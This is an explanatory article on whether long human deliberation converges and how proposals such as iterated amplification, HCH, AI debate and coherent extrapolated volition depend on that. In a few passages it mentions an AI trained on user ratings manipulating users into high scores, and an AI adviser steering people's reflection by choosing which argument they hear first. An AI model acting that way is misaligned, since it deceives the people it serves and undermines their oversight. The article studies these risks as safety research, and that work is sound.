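# Does long human deliberation end in agreement, and does amplification depend on it?

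## What it means for deliberation to converge

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons and evidence about a question, alone or with others, before answering it. Juries, expert panels and citizens' assemblies deliberate, and so does a person deciding whether to take a job. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied how deliberation affects opinions. It also matters in AI safety, because several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems, or for choosing their goals, appeal to what people would conclude if they could think for much longer than they can now.

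Suppose a thousand people each spent a year on a hard question, such as which of two patients should get the only available kidney, or how likely a new technology is to cause a catastrophe. Or suppose one person spent that year a thousand times, starting fresh each time. Would the answers converge? Nobody has run either experiment. Researchers have run many shorter ones, but their results are hard to compare because "converge" can refer to at least four different findings.

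### Agreement, repeatability, stability and accuracy

*Agreement across people* means that the spread of answers within a group shrinks as its members deliberate. A group can agree completely on an answer that no other group would give. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* reports an Exxon-funded experiment in which Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman put 3,048 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 mock juries of six. Each jury considered one of fifteen injury cases and had half an hour to agree unanimously on punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment in addition to compensation. Of the juries, 82% agreed on a dollar amount. The researchers then drew one jury at random for each case, drew another set of fifteen in the same way, and compared the verdicts. The typical correlation between two such sets was 0.24, so differences between the cases accounted for about 6% of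 the variation in awards. The rest depended on which jury heard the case. Discussion also pushed the juries apart. Their awards had a standard deviation of about $14 million, compared with $2.7 million for the median figures that their members had written down beforehand.

*Repeatability* means that separate groups or procedures reach the same answer to the same question, which those dollar verdicts failed to do. Its opposite is path dependence, where the end point depends on the starting point, the order of discussion or the procedure. The Phoenix juries agreed much more closely when they rated the deserved punishment from 0 to 8, and the correlation between sets of verdicts rose to 0.69. They had fairly similar views of how bad the conduct was but no common way of turning those views into dollar amounts. Repeatability can therefore depend on the form of the answer as much as on the thinking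 behind it.

Repeatability does not require agreement. If two separately recruited panels each vote sixty to forty for the same plan, the verdict repeats while the members stay divided. Nor does it guarantee a correct answer. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reconvened the same online juries on similar cases and changed the members' pseudonyms, so that they did not know they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, in part because discussion hardened whatever majority they began with. A jury of that kind whose first majority is mistaken will be mistaken reliably. (This is also an easier test than the Phoenix one, since the same people sat both times.)

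*Stability* means that an answer survives further time and argument. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the kidney question in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one pairing, the first patient stood to gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second stood to gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three. The two also differed in weight and in the hours they could expect to work. Choices split 53 to 47, but individual participants were mostly consistent. Each chose the patient they usually favored about 86% of the time, on a measure that cannot fall below 50%.

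In two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, participants changed their answers to controversial pairings 10 to 18% of the time, though only the order of presentation was new. So the thousand copies of one person would not all begin their year with the same answers. The studies tested only whether answers stayed the same over time, since nobody argued with the participants between sessions.

*Accuracy* means that the answer is correct, where a correct answer exists. An answer can be accurate without having any of the other three properties. For example, one member of a committee estimating a mountain's height might hit on the right figure, persuade nobody and drop it the next morning, while a second committee settles on a different number. Accuracy is also the only one of the four properties that an observer cannot judge from the answers alone. If a question has a single correct answer, incompatible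 answers from two groups show that at least one group is wrong, but matching answers do not prove that either is right, because the groups may share a mistake.

### Measuring a change of mind

The usual method is to put the same survey question to people before and after they deliberate. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, place each answer on a line from 0 (fully against a policy) to 1 (fully for it), with 0.5 as neutral. They measure agreement by the fall in the standard deviation, the typical distance of members' answers from the group's mean:

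H = (standard deviation before) − (standard deviation after)

A positive H means the group members' positions moved closer together. H reaches its largest possible value, 0.5, when half the members start at 0 and half at 1, and everyone ends at the same point, wherever that point is.

Their second measure follows the mean:

P = (mean after − mean before) × S

Here S is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. If a group's mean goes from 0.6 to 0.7, it has moved towards the nearer extreme, and P is +0.1. Researchers call this polarization, though in everyday speech the word suggests two camps moving apart. A group can polarize in the technical sense while its members come to agree more. P can also be negative when a group ends up further from neutral than it began. If the mean goes from 0.6 to 0.1, P is −0.5, but the distance from neutral grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

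Neither number shows who moved past whom. For that, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). Take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who was more in favour before is still more in favour afterwards. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) ÷ (all pairs)

A τ of 1 means that people's order did not change, and −1 means that it completely reversed. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, τ is still 1.

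| | Before | After, case 1 | After, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Person B | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Person C | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person D | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.224 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| τ against the "before" answers | | 1 | −1 |

Before the discussion, the squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.224. Afterwards the average is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is 0.079, so H is about 0.145 in both cases. P is undefined because a mean of exactly 0.5 is equally far from both extremes. The four people form six pairs, which all keep their order in case 1 and reverse it in case 2. If only B and C had traded places, five pairs would have kept their order and one would have reversed, so τ would be 0.67 and the standard deviation would still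 be 0.079.

In case 1 everyone moved slightly towards the middle. In case 2 the policy's firmest opponent and firmest supporter swapped positions. Goyal and colleagues regard the first pattern as consistent with conformity, and reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered the substance. That is plausible but not safe to assume, because one excellent argument that moves everybody equally leaves τ at 1, and people who answer at random push it towards zero.

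### Why a control group has to answer twice

Some movement between two surveys has nothing to do with deliberation. People answer 7 one week and 5 the next without having changed their minds, and the first survey may prompt them to think about the issue. Extreme answers also tend to be followed by milder ones by chance alone. If both sets of answers were independent random numbers, the correlation between a person's first answer and the change in their answer would still be about −0.71, which looks like a strong softening of views.

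The remedy is to randomly assign some people to answer both surveys and do nothing else. Goyal and colleagues had such controls for two large online deliberative polls, in which a representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and answers the survey again. The controls' opinions converged on almost every question. The variance of their answers (the square of the standard deviation) rose on only 2 of 71 questions in the 2022 event and 1 of 44 in 2023. In 2022 the median fall in variance was 6.8% for the controls and 4.0% for those who deliberated. Since simply asking people twice produced the larger fall, the 4.0% fall is not evidence that discussion increased agreement.

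Opinions also reshuffled considerably without deliberation. The median τ among controls was 0.296 in 2022 and 0.385 in 2023, where 1 would mean no reshuffling. It was lower still among those who deliberated, at 0.248 and 0.327. Deliberation reshuffled opinion further on nearly every question, but the extra effect was small compared with the reshuffling among controls. A before-and-after study with no control group is therefore weak evidence of what deliberation did.

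### Agreement is not compromise

People can agree on a decision while believing different things. Luskin and colleagues observe that people compromise only when their attitudes have not converged. The research group Forethought gives an example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob starts to recycle and Annie stops littering. Both think the world has improved, but neither has changed their mind about what matters most.

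The Phoenix juries' verdicts do not show whether the jurors came to agree privately. Jurors were told to reach a unanimous verdict, and the procedure did not collect their private dollar figures afterward. A juror who signed for a million dollars may have come to believe that amount was right, or may have agreed only to end the deliberation. Deliberative polls avoid this problem because participants fill in anonymous questionnaires and do not have to reach a joint decision.

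Whether compromise is good enough depends on the purpose. It may work very well for dividing resources between people with different aims, and Forethought thinks trade between people who still disagree is a more likely route to an excellent future than general moral convergence. Compromise doesn't help in finding out whether a bridge will hold, because averaging two engineers' estimates gives a number that neither of them believes.

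### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a bridge will hold eventually becomes clear to everyone, but philosophers dispute whether questions of value have correct answers at all. Instead of a correct answer, Luskin and colleagues use the "full-consideration attitude", the view a person would hold after unlimited reflection with unlimited information. They treat it as a conceptual standard and concede that nobody ever knows it. Nothing in the definition requires two people to have the same full-consideration attitude, so a discussion that brought each of them closer to their own might leave them further apart. More disagreement after deliberation is therefore not by itself a sign that deliberation failed.

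Many disputes mix the two kinds of question. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, in which case better evidence could end the dispute. Forethought accepts that much moral disagreement is of this sort, but doubts that long reflection would remove the rest. It compares people who reflect to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they are close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If reflection were a pure random walk, a hundred times as many steps would mean ten times the spread. Reflection presumably isn't that aimless, since good reasons should pull people in particular directions, but how strongly they pull is in dispute. Agreement after an afternoon's discussion is therefore weak evidence about what would happen over the year in the opening question.

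### Why proposals about AI depend on this

*Societal and technological progress*, an essay critical of much thinking about AI alignment, suggests that this thinking rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational agents with ample time, information and freedom from bias end up with a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. The axiom combines agreement, repeatability and accuracy, and particular proposals rely on different parts of it.

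*Iterated amplification* trains an AI on answers that a human produces by splitting a question into parts and giving them to copies of the current AI. The process then repeats with the improved AI. It is meant to approximate what the human would conclude with far more time. If the conclusion depends on how the human happened to split the question, the trained AI's answers will too.

In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) states the hypothesis behind this method, that the most convincing play will yield true and useful answers. It also warns that debate might magnify a weak judge's biases as readily as a strong judge's good sense. Debate needs accurate judges, and agreement among judges doesn't show that they are accurate, because judges who share a bias would also agree.

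*Idealized reflection* defines good values as those a person or group would endorse with far more time and knowledge and no errors of reasoning. Forethought expects that advanced AI will let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, a larger version of the thousandfold year in the opening question. If those runs end in different places, the definition does not give even one person a single set of values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that individuals and cultures will still disagree even under ideal reflection. It proposes that an AI recognize such cases and either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or return the question to humans for more deliberation.

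## What iterated amplification and debate ask of human deliberation

Developers can train an AI system on human judgments only where humans judge well, and on many important tasks they don't. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's choice may be far from the best one, and it takes ten years to see how the system performs. Training on an easier measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, could produce an AI that manipulates users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification and AI debate are both meant to build a better judgment from small steps that a person can handle, so both depend on how people reason through those steps.

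### Iterated amplification, step by step

Amplification starts with a human expert, H, and a question-answering model, X. Each round goes as follows:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H can ask several more, and a separate copy answers each.
3. H reads the replies and writes an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train X to give that final answer directly, in a single step.
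5. The next round begins with the improved X.

Write Amplify(X) for the team made up of H and the copies. The simplest version, in the definition that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives, trains the model again and again to imitate the team that contains it. With n counting the rounds:

Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(Xₙ)

At first X answers at random, so H works alone and X learns to copy H's simplest answers. H can then use X's answers to help answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn.

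Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line and an express bus line, and compares them over twenty years. (The figures are invented.) H splits the question in two, then splits each half again:

- Which line is better?
  - How much more travel time would the tram save?
    - How many people would ride each line? *Tram 10,000 a day, bus 8,000.*
    - How many minutes would each rider save? *Tram 12, bus 9.*
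  - How much more would the tram cost?
    - What would each line cost to build? *Tram $90 million, bus $20 million.*
    - What would each line cost to run? *Tram $2 million a year, bus $3 million.*

In the first round H answers the four bottom questions unaided, and X learns those answers. In the second, H asks X the same four questions and combines the replies. The tram saves 120,000 minutes a day and the bus 72,000, so the tram saves 800 more hours a day, or 4.8 million over twenty years of 300 days each. The tram costs $70 million more to build and $20 million less to run, so it costs $50 million more overall. X then learns to answer both middle questions in one step. In the third round H asks X only those two, and has to decide whether 4.8 million hours are worth $50 million. H picks the tram if an hour is worth $15, which values the time at $72 million, but picks the bus if an hour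 is worth $8, which values it at $38.4 million.

The value placed on an hour comes only from H. Christiano and colleagues say that they have no external measure of a good answer, and that the standard lies only in how H combines the parts. They hope X will learn H's values along with the skills.

The answer also depends on which subquestions H asks. The transit example from Christiano and colleagues includes the disruption that construction causes. If H asks about it, and a copy of X estimates that building the tram would cost local shops $30 million, the tram's extra cost rises to $80 million and the bus is the better choice even at $15 an hour. Another expert, or the same expert on another day, might never ask, so the procedure is path-dependent. H can reduce this dependence by asking X what the list leaves out, and Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated X to help find subquestions.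 But that X will have learned from earlier rounds, including their omissions.

The method depends on the assumption that a human coordinating several copies of X does better than a single copy. The improvement can be small, since X can learn even from a team that is 10% better than its members. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organizations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting aims that copies of X would not have.

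Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. However, a fixed program split the puzzles, and every puzzle had a correct answer. The results show that the loop can work when the splits are good. The team acknowledges that this does not show whether people can split real tasks, which later trials examined.

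### HCH and its fixed points

If the rounds went on forever and X learned perfectly, X might reach a state in which another round changed nothing:

X = Amplify(X)

Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point, and this one is known as HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man, Hugh, who owns a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this, for now, "our best way to precisely specify" a person's "enlightened judgment", but adds that it has plenty of problems.

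If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of consultation never ends and none of the Hughs works on the question. The commenter Vaniver suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can, split the rest, and pass down a note of how far the splitting has gone.

Another commenter, cousin_it, worried that the process might have many fixed points, some of them strange. HCH is a self-consistent set of answers, and more than one such set can exist. Suppose Hugh is asked "Is this plan safe?", puts the question to the machine and repeats its reply. Since the machine gives the answer Hugh would give, "yes" and "no" are equally consistent. In cousin_it's own example, the machine returns an answer that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer, so that answer is repeated all the way up the tree.

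Christiano agreed that unless the questions are "well-founded", choosing the person does not settle what HCH is, and he said he would not count on a method "magically" finding the good solution. Questions are well-founded if every chain of subquestions eventually reaches one that Hugh answers alone. The bottom answers then depend only on Hugh, the answers one level up depend on Hugh and the bottom answers, and so on to the top, so only one set of answers is possible. Hugh could keep the questions well-founded by consulting the machine only about questions smaller than his own, as he does in the tram example and as a third commenter, Richard_Kennaway, proposed.

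The rule removes self-supporting answers but doesn't change how Hugh splits questions, so if Hugh forgets about construction work, an HCH built on him will leave it out too. The argument also depends on Hugh always answering the same question in the same way, and participants in the kidney studies did not do that. For a real person, HCH would at best specify a range of answers with a probability for each.

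### Can many short thoughts replace one long one?

The hope that amplification captures long deliberation depends on three claims: that a human who thinks for a long time reaches better answers, that HCH gives the same benefits as that long deliberation, and that amplification gives the same benefits as HCH. The second claim is a conjecture, and sceptics object that nobody has given a reason to believe it. The third is about training, and the puzzle experiments give it limited support.

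No single person in HCH thinks for long. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what a ten-level tree could do if each person had one day and could ask the next level ten questions. Such a tree holds about 1.1 billion people, who together do about three million years of work in one-day pieces. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, provided its members could point one another to stored material. He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

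Some long tasks consist of many short ones. An official who spent ten years comparing every transit system would mostly make small, separate comparisons, which could be divided among copies of that official. The tree seems to work much less well when thinking changes the thinker. After a year of calculus, a student sees problems differently and could not fully explain the difference in a memo. A tree that keeps only what its members write down loses the rest at the end of each day. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised this objection with Christiano and doubted that such a procedure could follow the course of a person's long reflection.

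On questions of fact, a weaker version of the middle claim is enough. The tree has to find the right answer, but it doesn't have to reproduce how one person would think over many years, and people can test it on questions whose answers they know. Errors still accumulate. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each extra level in their puzzles, because one correct answer required several correct answers below it. If each of the four bottom answers about the tram had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four would be right 81% of the time. Extra subquestions could catch some of the mistakes.

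Questions of value have no answer key, so the tree's answers have to be compared with those Hugh would reach after long reflection. If Hugh's tree gives $8 as the value of an hour of travel, and Hugh would settle on $15 after a year's thought, the tree has failed by its own standard, but nobody would know unless Hugh spent the year thinking about it.

### AI debate

Debate turns the search for considerations into a contest. Under the rules in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both improve by playing against each other, as game-playing programs do. After training, users need only the opening answer.

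The question in their example is where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped after the passport remark would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

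The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies will usually lose to an equally capable opponent, so agents that play to win will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a short debate can settle a large question. Suppose an agent claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The agent must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it, so if the agent's two figures add up to 170, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, the agent has to divide that half the same way, and after about ten divisions they disagree over whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that number without counting the others. In theory, with perfect play, a judge of modest computing power could settle any question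 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

In the early theory of debate, the honest agent might have to simulate an AI system for an exponentially large number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which the honest agent needs far fewer, even against a dishonest agent that uses exponentially many. This reduces the computation the honest agent needs but does not make the judge more reliable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reviews earlier trials of whether debate improves judges' accuracy and reports that their results were mixed.

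The primes example ends with a fact that anyone can check, but a debate about the tram might end with the question of what price to put on an hour. Agents will learn to defend the tram if the judge they train before prices an hour at $15, and the bus if the judge prices it at $8, without needing to lie in either case. Irving and colleagues recognize that someone could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog and still doubt it on complex moral questions. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. One of their suggestions is a majority vote among several judges, which would cancel out individual lapses but not a shared bias.

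Debate also needs the judge's view to settle by the last statement, so that further argument would no longer change it. Irving and colleagues say the method is not working if every new statement still swings the judge to the other side, and they propose checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. For questions that no debate of practical length can resolve, they would instruct judges to reward an agent who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Judges must not accept such admissions too easily, because debate is useless if "nobody can know" always wins.

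Debate depends less than amplification on a person's ability to think of the right subquestions. If the first agent ignores the disruption from building the tram, the second can win by mentioning it. The judge then has to recognize that the point matters, and how much, after hearing from two agents who may both be far more capable than the judge.

### Dai and Christiano on what an AI must know about reflection

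In the comments on the 2017 post *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Dai and Christiano argued over how much an AI must know about where human reflection leads. Christiano began by agreeing that people need to understand deliberation better to be confident in any plan for aligning AI. Dai replied that he saw two kinds of understanding that would help. People might work out what good reasoning is, define it formally and show why the definition is correct. Or they might define ideal reasoning by its results, as the range of conclusions a group of humans would reach in an ideally safe and supportive environment, and then show that a practical procedure yields nearly the same range.

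Dai thought Christiano was relying on the second kind and doubted that it could succeed. Nobody can observe what the ideal group would conclude about a philosophical question, so nobody can compare the procedure's answers with the group's. Even if the two matched on the questions people can check, they might differ on others. The group would also spend much of its time deciding how to deliberate, and might later abandon whatever rules it chose. Dai questioned whether such groups would converge, or would diverge depending on the question and who was in the group at the start.

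Christiano answered that an aligned AI "doesn't need to share human preferences-on-reflection". It needs to be competent and to help humans stay in control of it while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, which includes trying different approaches and reconciling different perspectives. He added that competence can be an empirical matter. Dai objected that an AI unable to work out a person's considered values seems incompetent in an important way, and probably has other gaps too. Christiano then asked why the standard should be so high. He said he trusts his own future reasoning, even though his future self will use toasters and textbooks without a philosophical account of how their makers think. Dai responded that people have plenty of evidence that toasters and human-written textbooks don't permanently derail anyone's thinking, but no comparable evidence about the AI procedure.

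Christiano's reply removes the most demanding requirement, that the AI predict where deliberation will end. If two societies reflect for a century and end up with different values, an AI that served both has not failed. But the AI would be advising people while they reflected, and if deliberation is path dependent, an adviser can change where they end up by choosing which argument they hear first, without lying. Christiano's condition that humans stay in control would have to cover this kind of influence, which is hard to test for when nobody knows where people would have ended up without the advice. The condition also does not specify which humans are in control. A divided society would have to agree on a procedure, though it could do so by compromise.

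### When waiting is expensive

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell propose a fallback for disagreements that survive even reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together and no longer need revising. The fallback is to take an action that is reasonable on either view or to return to human deliberation. This can take time, and Irving and Askell concede that a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right at once. But they believe that over the long term, doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. It may not be the best choice, they say, but it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI.

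Let p be the chance of choosing correctly now, q the chance after more deliberation, L the loss from a wrong choice and c the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

(q − p) × L > c

When people disagree because they lack evidence, q can be well above p, and a large L justifies a long delay. If the disagreement would survive unlimited reflection, even the meaning of "correct" is in doubt, and waiting gains little while still incurring c. Handing the question back therefore helps least with the disagreements that Irving and Askell expect to last.

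The kidney question from the opening section shows how large c can be. A donated kidney stays usable for a day or two at most. If the AI returns the question to a closely divided committee that then deliberates for a week, neither patient gets the organ, which both sides consider the worst result. Hospitals avoid this by following allocation rules that officials settled in advance, when delay did little harm. The officials only had to compromise on a common rule, which they could do without agreeing about the value of a year of life.

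Other decisions involve both harmful delay and an irreversible act. Suppose an AI could design a genetic change that would wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, so many would die during a long delay, but a mistaken release might be permanent. Both camps might accept a small trial on an isolated island, which would fit Irving and Askell's advice better than a full release or an indefinite wait.

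Their comparison with a world without powerful AI also assumes that nobody else is using such a system. If several organizations have these systems and one system waits, the others may decide the matter. Irving and colleagues attached a similar condition to debate in 2018, writing that waiting for strong agents trained in this way would preserve most of the value "as long as the delay is acceptable".

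### Which proposal needs which property

Idealized reflection requires the most from deliberation because it defines good values as the ones deliberation would end in. Examples are coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, and the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps. Amplification and debate require less on factual questions, where the goal is accuracy and people can test for it on problems with known answers. On questions of value, they require most of what idealized reflection does, because there is no other standard for judging their answers.

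| Proposal | Agreement across people | Repeatability | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Not if the aim is one person's judgment | Yes: different reasonable splits should give the same answer | Yes: the person should combine the same parts in the same way next time | Yes, on factual subquestions |
| HCH as a person's "enlightened judgment" | No | Yes: one fixed point, and little dependence on how the person splits questions | Yes: more levels or more time should not overturn the answer | Yes, on facts; on values HCH is itself the standard |
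| AI debate | Not on facts; on values, if one system must serve everyone | Yes: another competent judge should reach the same verdict | Yes: the verdict should survive the next argument | Yes: judges must favor true answers over false ones |
| Idealized reflection | Only if it must give everyone the same values | Yes: different starting points and orders should lead to the same place | Yes: the end point should need no further revision | Yes, on facts; on values only if correct answers exist apart from reflection |
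| An AI that leaves reflection to people | Only on who decides, and by what procedure | No, provided the AI does not steer the result | No: people may keep changing their minds | Yes: the AI must be competent and must notice its own influence |
| Inaction or further deliberation | Not at first; if delay is costly, people need at least a compromise | No | Only once people act on the answer | Yes: the AI must recognize which questions divide people and what waiting costs |

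## Defining good values by what people would conclude after long reflection

Ancient Greeks who had to choose goals for a superintelligent AI might have asked for glorious deaths in battle. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses this example to argue against giving such a system a fixed list of values, since people today may be making mistakes just as large. The alternative is to describe a process for working out what is good, and have the AI act on whatever that process would conclude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *indirect normativity*. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which w is a possible world and U(w) is its value:

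U(w) = how good a person would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection

The AI then takes the action with the highest expected U. If two equally good processes would lead the same person to opposite judgments of w, U(w) has no single value and the AI has no definite goal.

### One person with unlimited time

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely using only one person. To his knowledge, his was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, a bar he called "not terrible". He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

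The definition begins with a record of how a real person responds to many inputs. The simplest mathematical model that reproduces the record stands in for the person. The definition then places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with an extremely powerful computer and no deadline. They can study ethics, run experiments or set up communities of thinkers there before outputting a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The simulated person can use the computer to work out what is happening in the real world, so the number can serve as a score for how well the AI is doing there.

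Nobody has to run this simulation. An AI that understood the definition could predict some of the person's conclusions, such as that murder is bad, and could learn more by watching or questioning real people.

Christiano's definition involves only one person, so it doesn't need agreement across people. It also doesn't need reflection to be repeatable in order to be definite, because one model in one environment gives one output. But if reflection is strongly path-dependent, that output will depend as much on accident as on the person's values. Recording the person on a Tuesday instead of a Monday might give the AI a different goal. The "not terrible" bar requires nearly all the possible outputs to be tolerable, but they don't have to match. Too many might be intolerable if long isolation warps the person's judgment or if the person isn't capable enough to use the computer well.

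### Acting only where people agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would act on what the people now alive would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. He called what a person would want under these conditions their extrapolated volition.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as something Fred wants.

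Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person's later wishes depend on chance. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

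| What the extrapolation shows | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Clear agreement that something must not happen | Prevents it |
| Clear agreement on a particular future | Helps to bring it about, but only with more agreement than prevention needs |
| Wishes that diverge, or depend on choices people have yet to make | Leaves the options open |
| Too much spread and muddle to tell what people want | Stops and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely |

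Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not pushing them to fill their lives with cheesecake. In his later account, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

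The proposal therefore assumes convergence on a few large questions and tolerates disagreement elsewhere. However, leaving a disputed question alone can favor one side. If people's extrapolated volitions split evenly over whether farm animals matter, an AI that does nothing leaves the farms running. Yudkowsky expects, though, that a small group strongly opposed to animal cruelty would prevail if everyone else cared little.

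It would not help against a majority that cares a great deal. In 2004 Yudkowsky described a possible outcome in which 80% of humanity agrees on selfish rules and votes to exclude the other 20%. He declined to prevent this by writing rights into the system, because if he wrote down ten he would expect to get at least three wrong. He allowed for a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off. His later account adds a yes-or-no check on the result for all of humanity, based on the extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to the project. After a "no", the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. After a second "no", it would shut down.

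Yudkowsky also accepts that different starting rules might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He is content with that as long as they are nice places to live. He intends the whole scheme only as a first step, to find out what procedure humanity would prefer to it. Soon after writing down how much agreement each kind of action needs, he made those rules optional because they might make it too hard to switch to something better.

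If an extrapolation found no agreement on anything, Yudkowsky would conclude that the designers had probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. That is reasonable when the method fails to find even a shared wish not to be turned into paperclips. But designers who discard every incoherent result and keep the first coherent one learn little from its coherence. Yudkowsky warns that a version that passed after a dozen tries would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

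### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would have real people do the reflecting. In a passage of *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines that humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then takes its time to consider which possible future would be best, a period he calls the Long Reflection. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. The purpose is to avoid irreversible choices in the meantime, such as whether to spread to the stars, an example included in *Quotes about the long reflection*.

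Because real people do the thinking, nobody has to define an ideal person or trust an AI's prediction of one. People can also change the procedure as they learn. But the plan has two demanding conditions. Everyone able to take an irreversible step must refrain from taking it for the whole period, and people must then agree on what to do, or at least accept a compromise.

Deciding when to stop is a particular problem, because a society might still be changing its mind after ten thousand years, and whoever chose the stopping point would partly determine the conclusion. Humanity would also reflect only once, so nobody would find out whether a second, equally careful reflection would have ended differently. Advanced AI might shorten the wait by simulating centuries of thought, but people would again have to decide which simulated thinkers to trust.

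### Which ideal self?

According to *ideal-adviser theories*, what is good for a person is roughly what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want for them. The philosopher Peter Railton defended an influential version in the 1980s, and the "full-consideration attitude" from the opening section is closely related. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended these theories as a promising basis for the values of a superintelligent AI.

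In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that any single fully informed self exists. To compare possible lives, such a self has to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel's example is an Amish life, part of which is not knowing what the outside world offers. Someone who remembers other lives cannot experience that one as an Amish person does. If they forget each life before starting the next, all the memories have to return together at the end, and nobody knows how a mind would react to that.

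Rosati argued that people's characters affect what they notice and how much it moves them. Someone whose character lets them fully appreciate a life of solitary study may be unable to appreciate a life of parties. A version of that person changed enough to appreciate both might have so little in common with the original person that the original has no reason to take the changed version's advice.

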